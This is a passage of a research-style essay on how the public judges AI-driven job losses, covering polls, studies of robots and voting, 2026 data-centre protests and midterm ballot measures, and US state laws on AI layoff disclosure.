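Politicians may also misjudge how voters see AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* put the same questions to 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought technology complements workers and favoured long-term measures. Their constituents were more likely to think it replaces workers, and wanted short-term protection from harm. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the makeup of the two groups. Politicians were more sceptical of the economic benefits in places with a lot of past automation, which suggests that seeing the effects up close can change their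 minds.

### How AI differs from a factory robot

Wu argued that people blamed foreigners for lost jobs partly because automation happened out of public view. With AI, employers themselves draw attention to the automation. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported that Amazon had announced 14,000 corporate layoffs, the first of a planned 30,000, and that Goldman Sachs was also planning layoffs. JPMorgan Chase and Walmart intended to hire more cautiously. All four cited AI as the reason. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said that many companies were holding down headcount because they expected and hoped to need fewer people.

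Such announcements make it easier to hold someone responsible. The spokesman in the Creekstown story explained a decision, whereas an executive who predicts job cuts and then makes them looks more like someone carrying out a plan. But the announcements could also reduce blame, since a firm that warns workers and explains its decision meets some of the usual conditions for a fair procedure. None of the experiments above tested which reaction is stronger.

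AI also reaches people who had little to fear from earlier machines. Anelli notes that workers who lost out to routine automation often didn't know what threatened their jobs, and that some responded by opposing immigration and trade. Office workers are often highly educated, so they may be quicker to identify the cause and connect it to a policy. They also have more reason to defend their specialised skills, which took years to build. The argument is plausible, but education could also make them more accepting of automation, since graduates in the four-country experiment thought it fairer than other people did.

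Another difference is that firms can train AI on their own workers' output. A company can train a customer service assistant on recorded calls, for example, and AI developers often ask for recordings of its best staff. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested how people react to learning this by showing 1,039 employed Americans one of two videos about what AI can do at work. Both videos described the same abilities, but only one explained that developers can train such systems on data from monitoring employees.

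Workers who learned about the training data became more protective of what they knew. Those with useful information in places such as personal email or their own AI prompts were about 6 per cent less willing to share it with their employer. Workers who learned about the data were also 10 per cent more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring, but only 3 per cent more likely to accept one for a ban on AI that automates the core of their job. They were less likely to agree that paying wages is enough to give employers ownership of what workers produce.

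That last answer comes close to a dual-entitlement judgement. Someone who agreed to recorded calls "for quality assurance" could reasonably say that using the recordings to replace her breaks the terms she is used to. However, the researchers did not ask whether the practice was unfair, and they attribute the results to self-interest, since workers who give away their expertise have less to bargain with later.

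After watching the video, 70 per cent of the workers wanted the right to negotiate over their own work data and sell it, but in the researchers' model this can backfire. If several employees know roughly the same things, a firm that buys data from one of them can bargain harder with the rest. Workers do better in the model if they own the data together, because the firm then can't use a deal with one worker to weaken the others' position.

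### Anger at AI or anger at elites

AI may also anger people because it is owned by a wealthy elite they already distrust. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* makes this case with American polls from December 2025 to March 2026. The firm argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat, in which a system "already rigged for the elite" uses new technology against them. In its view, voters are asking who is looking out for them, not whether AI is good or bad.

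The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each statement. The first question comes from a December survey of 6,265 people and the rest from a March survey of 6,594. Voters for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump appear separately because their answers differ greatly on some questions.

| Statement | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things in America are "rigged for the elite" | 64 | 88 | 67 | 41 |
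| Helping workers who lose jobs to AI matters more than incentives for tech companies | 58 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Tech companies should not make "unlimited profits from AI" and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 55 | 64 | 55 | 46 |
| A programme to protect workers should be paid for by taxing the companies that profit most from AI | 49 | 47 | 48 | 50 |
| The programme should be paid for by taxing net worth above $50 million | 27 | 33 | 26 | 20 |

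In each case respondents chose between two statements or said they were not sure. Only 26 per cent chose the statement that America is "mostly fair for everyone" and that people who work hard and follow the rules can get ahead, over the statement that it is rigged. The last two rows show the two answers to a single question about who should pay.

The wording probably influenced some of the answers. In the second question, the pro-business option asked people to accept companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US", which few would happily endorse. The option about helping workers mentioned only a cost to the companies' profits. Blue Rose also tests political videos by how much they increase support for Democrats, so it has an interest in finding that populist messages about AI are popular.

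The polls only partly support the argument about elites. Trump voters were more likely to call America mostly fair (47 per cent) than rigged (41 per cent), yet half of them put help for workers ahead of incentives for tech companies. Many people therefore seem to want AI companies to pay without believing that the whole economy is rigged. If people mainly resented the rich, a tax on large fortunes should have been about as popular as a tax on AI companies, but when respondents were asked who should pay, it received little more than half as much support. They seem to think that whoever profits from the damage should pay for it, which is a narrower idea than hostility to elites.

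When Blue Rose asked about claims made by leaders in government and the technology industry, 56 per cent of respondents distrusted the claim that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, and 67 per cent distrusted the claim that it would not cause widespread job losses. If people tolerate large income gaps as long as the winners seem to have earned their money, doubts about whether AI's gains will be shared, or whether companies took their training data fairly, could matter more than the size of the gains.

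Blue Rose did not ask the same questions about offshoring or factory robots, so its polls cannot show that AI provokes more anger at elites than either of those does. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other over the past year.

Still, the polls suggest that AI may fit neither of the older patterns. People can resent foreigners for offshoring but have nobody in particular to resent for factory robots. With AI, they can blame a few well-known companies, most of them domestic if they are American. Tariffs don't target domestic companies, so people who blame one are more likely to want it taxed or regulated. *Artificial Debates*, an essay on the politics of AI, predicts that an opportunistic political movement will organise this anger, with demands more radical than careful regulation. That is a forecast, but the polls do show an audience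 for such a movement.

### Is AI really the cause?

Employers blame AI for a growing share of layoffs. The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that tracks the reasons companies give for cutting jobs. Its figures appear in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November 2026, 28 per cent of that month's total. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 per cent of all cuts and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. The firm has counted 214,218 cuts attributed to AI since it began tracking them in 2023.

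Employers outside the technology industry are also starting to cite AI as a reason for layoffs. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as saying that consumer-products makers and insurers are now tying AI to long-term plans for how they work. The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

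These figures record the reasons employers give for job cuts, and they vary widely from month to month. November's count was more than 16 times October's, so employers must have blamed AI for fewer than 3 per cent of cuts in October. AI's real role in job cuts can't have grown nearly tenfold in a month. A few large announcements probably account for most of the rise, and some of them, like Procter & Gamble's, cover cuts that will take years to carry out.

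Total job cuts have fallen while those blamed on AI have risen. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41 per cent from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The fall is weak evidence on whether companies are blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because more than half of it came from government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025.

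The MIT economist David Autor told NBC News that some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they are making for more mundane reasons, such as a downturn or poor past decisions. The trade article *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported in October that the labour data did not support employers' explanations. Challenger and the labour-market data firm Lightcast suggest testing such claims by checking whether a company's plan names the work that AI will change.

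Research on the wider labour market has found little effect so far. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records. Most employers in the affected occupations had introduced chatbots, but two years after ChatGPT's launch they could rule out effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2 per cent. Employers had mainly reorganised tasks. The results run to about the end of 2024, when AI systems were much less capable than they are now. A small average effect is also compatible with layoffs at particular companies. The Chinese article notes that, according to several studies, AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but that early-career workers feel more of its effects.

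How people judge a layoff depends on what they believe caused it, even if they are wrong. Reading about machines made Ladreit's respondents slightly more willing to say that replacing workers with machines was justified, so employers may gain by blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, such as hiring too many people. If people realized that AI was not the cause, they might react as Di Tella and Rodrik's respondents did to management failures, by wanting more help for the workers and little protection for the firm.

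Many people seem more likely to believe the explanation. The 67 per cent who distrust assurances that AI will not cause widespread job losses have little reason to doubt an employer who says it already has. People would then blame AI for jobs lost to weak demand or bad management, the reverse of the pattern Wu described, in which people blamed foreigners for jobs that machines took.

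## Does resentment over lost jobs lead to votes, protest or withdrawal?

Industrial robots seem to have moved votes towards Donald Trump in the United States and towards the radical right in western Europe. These studies did not measure whether voters thought the job losses unfair, so anger at injustice is only one possible reason. There is less sign that AI is mobilising people. Many want politicians to act, but few do anything about it themselves, and expecting AI to destroy jobs seems to make people less willing to take part in politics. Americans did protest and vote against AI in 2026, but mostly against data centres, and mostly over electricity, water and public money.

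### Robots and the 2016 election

A town with many robots is usually a factory town, and factory towns have other reasons to be unhappy, so it proves little to show that such towns voted for Trump. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tried to separate the effect of robots from the rest. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and scored each one for how far robots had spread between 2011 and 2015:

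exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 2011 × national rise in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Suppose a tenth of an area's workers make cars, and carmakers nationwide add ten robots for every thousand workers. Cars then add 1 to the area's exposure score. The average score was 0.82. Because the robot figures are national, one local factory's decisions hardly affect its area's score.

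The researchers then measured how much the Republican share of the two-party vote rose from 2012 to 2016 in 3,108 counties. Each additional unit of exposure was associated with an extra rise of 2 percentage points. This fell to 1.2 points after they controlled for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and similar differences, and to 0.5 points when they compared only counties within the same state.

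An area's mix of industries in 2011 could reflect recent local troubles that also affected its vote. Frey and colleagues therefore used an instrumental-variable method, which recalculated exposure from each area's 1980 industry mix and kept only the part of its actual exposure that the older mix predicted. With all the other adjustments still in place, the estimate was 1.3 points per unit. A second version, which took the robot figures from ten European countries, gave a much larger but very imprecise estimate.

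An estimate of 1.3 means that a county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung to Trump by about 0.9 points more than a county at the 25th percentile. The average county swung by 5.9 points, so robots explain a small part of the change, but the election was close enough for that to matter. The table shows Trump's lead in three states as a percentage of votes, and what Frey and colleagues calculate it would have been if exposure had risen less. A minus sign means Hillary Clinton would have been ahead.

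| State | Actual lead | Rise in exposure 10% smaller | 75% smaller | 95% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |

Clinton needed all three states to win, and even with almost no new robots she would have taken Pennsylvania by only a hundredth of a per cent. If the calculation instead uses the 0.5 points from the simpler comparison within states, the changes shrink in proportion and only Michigan switches sides. I therefore consider the claim that robots swung the election possible but fragile, and the claim that they helped Trump somewhat fairly solid.

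Places that made cars in 1980 had been losing factory jobs for decades by 2016, often for reasons other than robots. Because the method relies on the 1980 mix of industries, any of its estimates may partly reflect that older discontent.

### The radical right in western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Measuring voters' exposure by their current jobs misses the people whom robots have already pushed out. For example, a man who would once have worked in a car plant and now delivers parcels would look safe from industrial robots.

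The researchers instead estimated which jobs a person of that kind would probably have held in his region before the robots arrived. They combined this with how easily machines can do those jobs and how fast his country was adopting robots that year. In *We Were the Robots* (2019), an earlier version covering 14 countries, they also used the pace of adoption in other countries as a stand-in for each country's own, because a slump or a change of government in France, for example, is less likely to affect how many robots foreign firms buy than how many French firms buy.

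People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th percentile, according to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked. This is a large gap, since average support for such parties was only about 5 per cent. It remained after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and worries about status. Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that exposure itself makes people more hostile to immigrants and more worried about their status, so these adjustments may hide part of the effect.

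It is less obvious why people who lose out to robots would turn right. Other researchers found that workers at risk from automation want government to do more about inequality, which ought to help the left. Yet in the 2019 version, Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties and some signs that the mainstream left lost votes. (Dolan reports a small gain for the radical left in the later study.) They suggest that voters no longer believe promises of redistribution, especially since the financial crisis, and that weaker unions have loosened the tie between factory workers and the left. Radical-right parties vaguely promise to protect people and take back control, which suits voters who aren't sure what has gone wrong. Stanig suspects that the decline of unions explains at least part of the turn to the right, though he and his colleagues were still collecting the data to test this.

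### Workers who gained

Most workers do not lose out from technology, and those who benefit also vote. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) followed the same British workers from year to year between 1997 and 2017 and compared their politics with their industry's investment in computers and software. Following the same people rules out the possibility that, for example, Conservatives simply choose to work in industries that use more computers.

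Digital investment raised the wages of workers with middle or high levels of education. As their industries digitalised, these workers became more likely to vote, to support the Conservative Party, and to support whichever party was in government. Some unskilled workers moved towards right-wing populists instead. The researchers therefore see digitalisation as a stabilising force for the majority and a source of discontent for a minority. Their sample covered only people who stayed in the labour market, so it offers little evidence about people who lost a job and gave up looking.

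The first evidence on AI and actual votes also concerns people who benefited from AI. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) measured how many AI-related vacancies each American county had relative to its unemployed. Where this measure rose by one standard deviation, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 points between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They attribute this partly to moderate voters who rewarded the party in the White House for a better local economy, and partly to educated, left-leaning workers who moved in for the jobs.

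This looks like the reverse of the result for robots, but the two measures capture different things. Vacancies measure where AI creates work, and counties with many AI engineers are rarely the ones where software has replaced call-centre staff. The result therefore doesn't show that people who lose jobs to AI will vote for the left or for the incumbent.

### Hardship or injustice?

None of these studies measures perceived fairness. They show that people in exposed places or occupations voted differently, which could be because they were poorer, were frightened, lived in declining towns or thought someone had wronged them. Gallego and colleagues point out that digitalisation can change people's votes even if they never connect it with what is happening to them at work, in which case they cannot be judging whether it is fair.

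Voting records show a different pattern from the survey experiments. In the surveys, stories about trade moved people more than stories about machines, and only offshoring made respondents rate leaders with authoritarian traits more highly. In elections, Colantone says, those who lose from globalisation and those who lose from automation tend to react in similar ways. One explanation is that survey respondents are mostly bystanders, who care about the reason for a layoff, while people who lose their livelihoods care mainly about the loss. Another is that workers blame the wrong cause, since a worker who thinks immigrants took his job will vote as if they had.

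Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54, in which 35 per cent named replacement by technology as a reason they were not working, slightly more than the 32 per cent who named jobs going overseas. Trump hardly mentioned technology in his campaign, so people who voted for him because of automation were not voting for a policy on it.

### Signing a petition

Politicians might turn this discontent into a movement by talking about it. Battiston and colleagues tested this in their survey of Americans, Germans and Italians in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised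 to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to support the technology and to protect workers.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those figures.

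| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene (points) | Willing to sign a petition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No detectable effect |

The pessimistic politician convinced people that something should be done but did not make them more likely to act. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, slightly overstates the result, because only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less likely to sign.

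Battiston and colleagues found that the drop came mostly from people who had no clear view of the technology beforehand. Hearing that the future is uncertain, or that all will be well, may have given them a reason not to act. A politician who promises to deal with a problem may also make a petition seem unnecessary, but the experiment could not test this because all three made promises.

Across the whole sample, 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. The link appeared at the end of the survey, because the polling company would not allow it earlier, and signing meant going to a public website. The researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one.

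When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer affected which policies they wanted. In the meantime, the United States had held an election and the German government had fallen. About half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, but for most of them this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

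Battiston and colleagues think parties had said so little about AI because the public leaned towards the middle, which left a party with an extreme position little to gain. Beliefs about AI's economic effects are also divided, with 37.5 per cent substituters and 33.5 per cent complementers in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. But the petition experiment took place before most of the job cuts that employers have blamed on AI, and people may respond differently to a warning about jobs once a neighbour has lost one.

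### Losing faith in democracy

Resentment can also make people give up on politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. More respondents thought AI replaces jobs than thought it creates them. Those who saw it as replacing jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in political questions about technology, even after the researchers allowed for respondents' politics, background and attitudes to technology.

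A survey like this cannot show which came first, because someone who already distrusts the government may also expect the worst from AI. The researchers therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, who read either that AI would replace human labour or that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development.

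The experiments compared a gloomy account with a hopeful one, so part of the difference may come from the hopeful one raising trust. They also do not show why trust fell, and Raff says in AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* that this needs more research. Trust may have fallen because people felt the outcome was already settled. Granulo suggests telling the public that democratic choices can still shape how AI affects work, which would help if this is the reason.

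These results are hard to reconcile with those of Battiston and colleagues, whose optimistic politician made people less willing to sign a petition while the pessimistic one made no difference. But the two teams asked people about different actions. Signing a petition is a quick way to demand action, while engaging with AI's future development sounds like a longer commitment. The pessimistic politician also offered a remedy along with the bad news, which could have kept people from feeling helpless.

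Other evidence also fits withdrawal. Anelli and colleagues (2019) found that people more exposed to robots felt less able to influence politics, and Golin and Rauh saw signs that bad news about automation made workers less likely to vote. If the British pattern also holds for AI, the workers who gain from it will vote more, and election results will understate the resentment of those who lose.

### Protest in 2026

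Machines have provoked violence before. Frey and colleagues recount that sawyers burned down a steam-powered sawmill in London in 1768, and that the British government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1813. Neither group could vote. Frey and colleagues also argue that resistance depends on how widely people share the gains, noting that telephone operators and dockers lost their jobs to machines in the twentieth century, but most workers then could move into better-paid work.

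In 2026 the most visible American protests concerned data centres. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) described signs opposing the centres in the Philadelphia suburbs in June and linked them to spreading anger over AI layoffs. But the complaints it listed were about noise, water, and electricity bills that had risen by as much as 267 per cent over five years in some areas. The environmental activist Erin Brockovich had collected nearly 4,000 complaints about data centres across the country.

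Jobs are part of the opposition to data centres, but mostly because the centres employ so few people. For *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, Lissner (2026) spoke to more than 300 Americans, who complained that data centres were a bad deal for the towns that host them because they received generous incentives, raised bills and created few permanent jobs. Some also worried that AI would harm their own job prospects, but Lissner, writing in February, expected job losses to become the next political issue and did not think they were driving the current one.

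Unions have been a more orderly outlet for anger about replacement itself. According to Garekar, the largest American union federation, the AFL-CIO, wants guarantees that AI will not lead to layoffs or pay cuts. A journalists' union won an arbitration case that forced the owner of the news site Politico to shut down two AI tools in May 2026, though the reason was that the tools had published reports full of errors without editorial review.

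The evidence on violence is much thinner. Garekar reports that law enforcement agencies in Philadelphia had warned that extremist groups could target data centres. The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as saying that what technology has done over the past 20 years makes many Americans doubt they will be among the winners. That doubt can make people hostile to the industry without making them violent.

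### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) both report that voters approved 40 of them. The result shows that local anger can survive a campaign and turn into votes, which the petition experiment gave little reason to expect. However, such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organised, so towns in general may not approve them at the same rate.

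Most Americans had no such measure on their ballot, but many had a candidate with a position on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had included hard-line stances against data centres in their platforms. In Texas, the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that one research group projects will cost close to $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

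How much this helped them is uncertain. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. But a candidate who opposed data centres in Texas was also running in a very good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. AI had also ranked low among voters' concerns in Blue Rose Research's polling earlier in the year.

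The results also don't show that people were voting about jobs. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) attributes the votes to anger at technology oligarchs, the water their buildings use and the heat they give off. One Texan organiser whom Ruddock quotes did make an argument about fairness, saying rural voters had understood that the people closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres. But he was objecting to who received public money, and someone could agree with him without minding that a bank had replaced its clerks with AI.

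Some voters may have used data centres to express a wider resentment of AI. A town can refuse a data centre permission to build, but residents have no equivalent vote on whether an employer may replace its staff. Respondents to the Creekstown survey had a similar problem, because they could choose a tariff but had no way to object to the machine. If voters in 2026 were in the same position, some of the votes against data centres came from people who were worried about work, though nobody can tell from the count how many. Blocking a data centre would do little to protect their jobs, because an insurer in the same town can replace its claims handlers with software that runs in another state.

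## What rules do people ask for, and what have governments done?

In surveys about AI and jobs, people ask for retraining first and regulation second. American legislatures have instead mostly passed rules that require employers to disclose when AI causes a layoff and to keep a person involved in dismissals. Taxes on automation and public stakes in AI companies remain proposals.

### The judgement behind each response

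When AI threatens a job, government can compensate the worker, protect the job or charge those who gain from the replacement. Compensation includes unemployment pay, retraining and, at its most generous, a basic income. It suits people who think the worker did nothing to deserve the loss, whatever they think of the employer. Protection means stopping or slowing the replacement, for example by reserving certain work for humans, and it suits people who think the firm had no good reason to replace its workers. Charges include taxes on automation, liability for lost jobs and public shareholdings in AI companies. Someone can accept every layoff and still support charges because she objects to who keeps the savings.

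Many recent laws do none of these things. Requiring a firm to announce its reasons, or a manager to check a computer's decision, addresses the complaint that the firm handled the layoff badly, which Fehr and Wu would class as a question of procedure. Under such rules, the firm can still replace anyone it likes, as long as it does so openly.

A tax on automation can also protect jobs, depending on its design. Suppose a firm can replace a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $20,000, saving $30,000. If the government taxes a fifth of that saving, the firm still gains $24,000 and replaces her. If it instead charges $35,000 a year for each replaced job, the firm would lose money by replacing her, so she would keep her job. Respondents who supported such a tax in Magistro and colleagues' four-country experiment might have wanted to raise revenue or to protect jobs.

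### What people choose

The survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians that compared AI with offshoring also asked people to evaluate possible policies. Retraining came first by a wide margin in both countries and across parties, according to Northeastern University. Greater regulatory oversight came second, also across parties, and larger safety nets came third. Magistro and her co-authors described the results in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025.

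Retraining is easy to agree on because supporting it doesn't require blaming anyone or stopping firms from automating. But "retraining" is a vague term, and "oversight" is equally vague. Magistro points out that retraining could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. An accountant could learn to use AI and stay in accounting, or retrain as an electrician, and a respondent who ranks "retraining" first has not chosen between these options.

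People may also choose retraining because it is the policy officials discuss most. *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025) cites an analysis of nearly 200 documents by governments, international organisations and consulting firms, which found an overwhelming emphasis on new skills and little attention to redistribution. The outcomes report from the Australian government's 2022 jobs summit dealt mainly with training and did not mention a basic income, shorter working hours or taxes on technology companies.

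Churchill and colleagues surveyed 1,035 Australians to find out whether the public wanted a wider choice of policies. People who expected technology to replace jobs supported a basic income, taxes on technology companies and training, but not limits on working hours. People who expected technology to outpace their skills stood out for their support for taxing technology companies. Those who expected technology to make work safer and easier to combine with private life supported training and limits on working hours. Training had the strongest support in every group.

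The researchers interpret the wish to tax technology companies as a judgement about fairness, that the companies bear some responsibility for the disruption they cause. That is reasonable, but people may also want to tax the companies simply because the companies have money. The survey also measured opinions only once, so respondents may have expected the worst from the companies' products because they already disliked the companies.

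Two studies that Churchill and colleagues cite link fairness to policy more directly. In one, people at greater risk from automation were more likely to want shorter working hours, but only if they cared strongly about fairness. In the other, people supported shorter hours more when researchers presented them as fair between generations than when they presented them as efficient.

In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people in January 2026 for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly warned against letting federal law override state AI rules. Among voters, 76 per cent agreed that the federal government should require employers to report layoffs caused by deploying AI, and 62 per cent believed that states should be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home.

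Disclosure may poll so well because people can support it whatever they think of the layoffs. Those who think firms are entitled to automate and those who don't may both want to know how often firms do so.

Toscano and Stone also asked whether companies should pay major fines when AI causes harm. Support ranged from 43 per cent if a chatbot gave a student incorrect help to 70 per cent if it gave instructions to a terrorist. None of the five scenarios involved a lost job, so the results provide little evidence about liability for displacement. The closest evidence is still Blue Rose Research's question, which combined that liability with limits on AI profits.

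Garekar reports a February 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which nearly two-thirds of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question covered AI in general, not only its effect on work.

### Notices and human checks

Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) acts require large American employers to give workers and officials advance notice of a mass layoff. New York, Connecticut and California have each extended these notices to cover AI, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The table shows the main measures and their status as of early December 2026.

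| Measure | What it requires, and of whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | Employers giving notice must disclose whether the layoffs are related to AI | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Employers must address in layoff notices whether AI or other technology is connected to the cuts, and tell applicants when they use AI in hiring | In force since October 2026 |
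| California's Senate Bill 951 | Employers giving notice of layoffs caused wholly or substantially by AI must name the job functions it will take over | Signed September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
| California's Senate Bill 947 | Employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers | Signed September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Private businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year on AI's effects on hiring and business practices | Passed both houses June 2026, then went to the governor |
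| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Listed companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining every quarter | Still a bill |

The simplest of these rules has had discouraging results in New York. In the year after the state added an AI checkbox to its layoff notice form, no employer's notice cited AI, Giella reports, even though employers across the country were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of job cuts. Either AI caused no large layoffs in New York, or employers are less willing to mention it on an official form than in an announcement. Companies may benefit from telling investors that AI will shrink the payroll, but they gain nothing by telling a labour department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will achieve little until the state makes clear what counts and whether an answer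 is mandatory.

The AI Labor Information Act would cover employers that are not laying anyone off. New York's legislature passed it in the rush of votes at the end of the legislative session (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its sponsors and union leaders later gathered in Rochester to urge Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

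California's Senate Bill 951 started out much stronger than the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) lists the successive drafts. The first would have required 90 days' notice from any firm that eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of its workforce through AI, whichever was less. Workers who received no notice could have claimed up to 60 days' back pay. Firms with more than 100 workers would have had to let displaced staff bid first for other positions, and firms that stopped hiring because of AI would have had to tell the state. Legislators cut the notice to 60 days, then removed the back pay, then the right to bid first, and finally the requirement to report hiring stops.

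The final law only requires employers to add information to layoff notices they already had to give. It leaves the old thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged, as the employment law firm Littler explains in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). According to Ogletree Deakins, another employment law firm, the existing act applies only to employers with at least 75 employees and to layoffs of at least 50. Under the first draft, an insurer with 200 staff that replaced 40 claims handlers with software would have had to give them 90 days' notice, but the final law requires none.

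Senate Bill 947 covers the use of software to choose whom to dismiss, but not the replacement of workers by software. If an employer relies mainly on an automated system to make a dismissal decision, a human reviewer must verify it using information from outside the system, and the employer must notify the employee, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). A company that replaces its whole call centre with AI complies with the law as long as a person made the decision. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports.

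Newsom's office lists the disclosure rule and the human check under the heading "Protecting workers" in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Only a few of the state's new laws protect workers in the stricter sense. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) names one that prohibits California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires employees and contractors of public schools to be people. Both laws restrict the state's own institutions, so no private owner could object. A third law requires private firms to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request, which gives them a reason to keep some staff but doesn't forbid them to cut the rest.

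These laws are modest, but they stand out because so little regulation came before them. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management the "wild west" in an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

The U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner introduced in the Senate in November 2025, would collect better information than the state notices. Besides layoffs, companies would have to count the positions they decided not to fill because AI could do the work. Firms can shrink by not hiring, and layoff notices don't record jobs lost this way. California's legislators dropped their own version of the requirement to count unfilled positions.

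The bill also has gaps. It covers listed companies and federal agencies from the start, but the Department of Labor would decide which private companies to include. Employers would have to report whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a company that automates during a downturn could honestly answer either way. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report. In June 2026, a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House, the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026).

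### Charging those who gain

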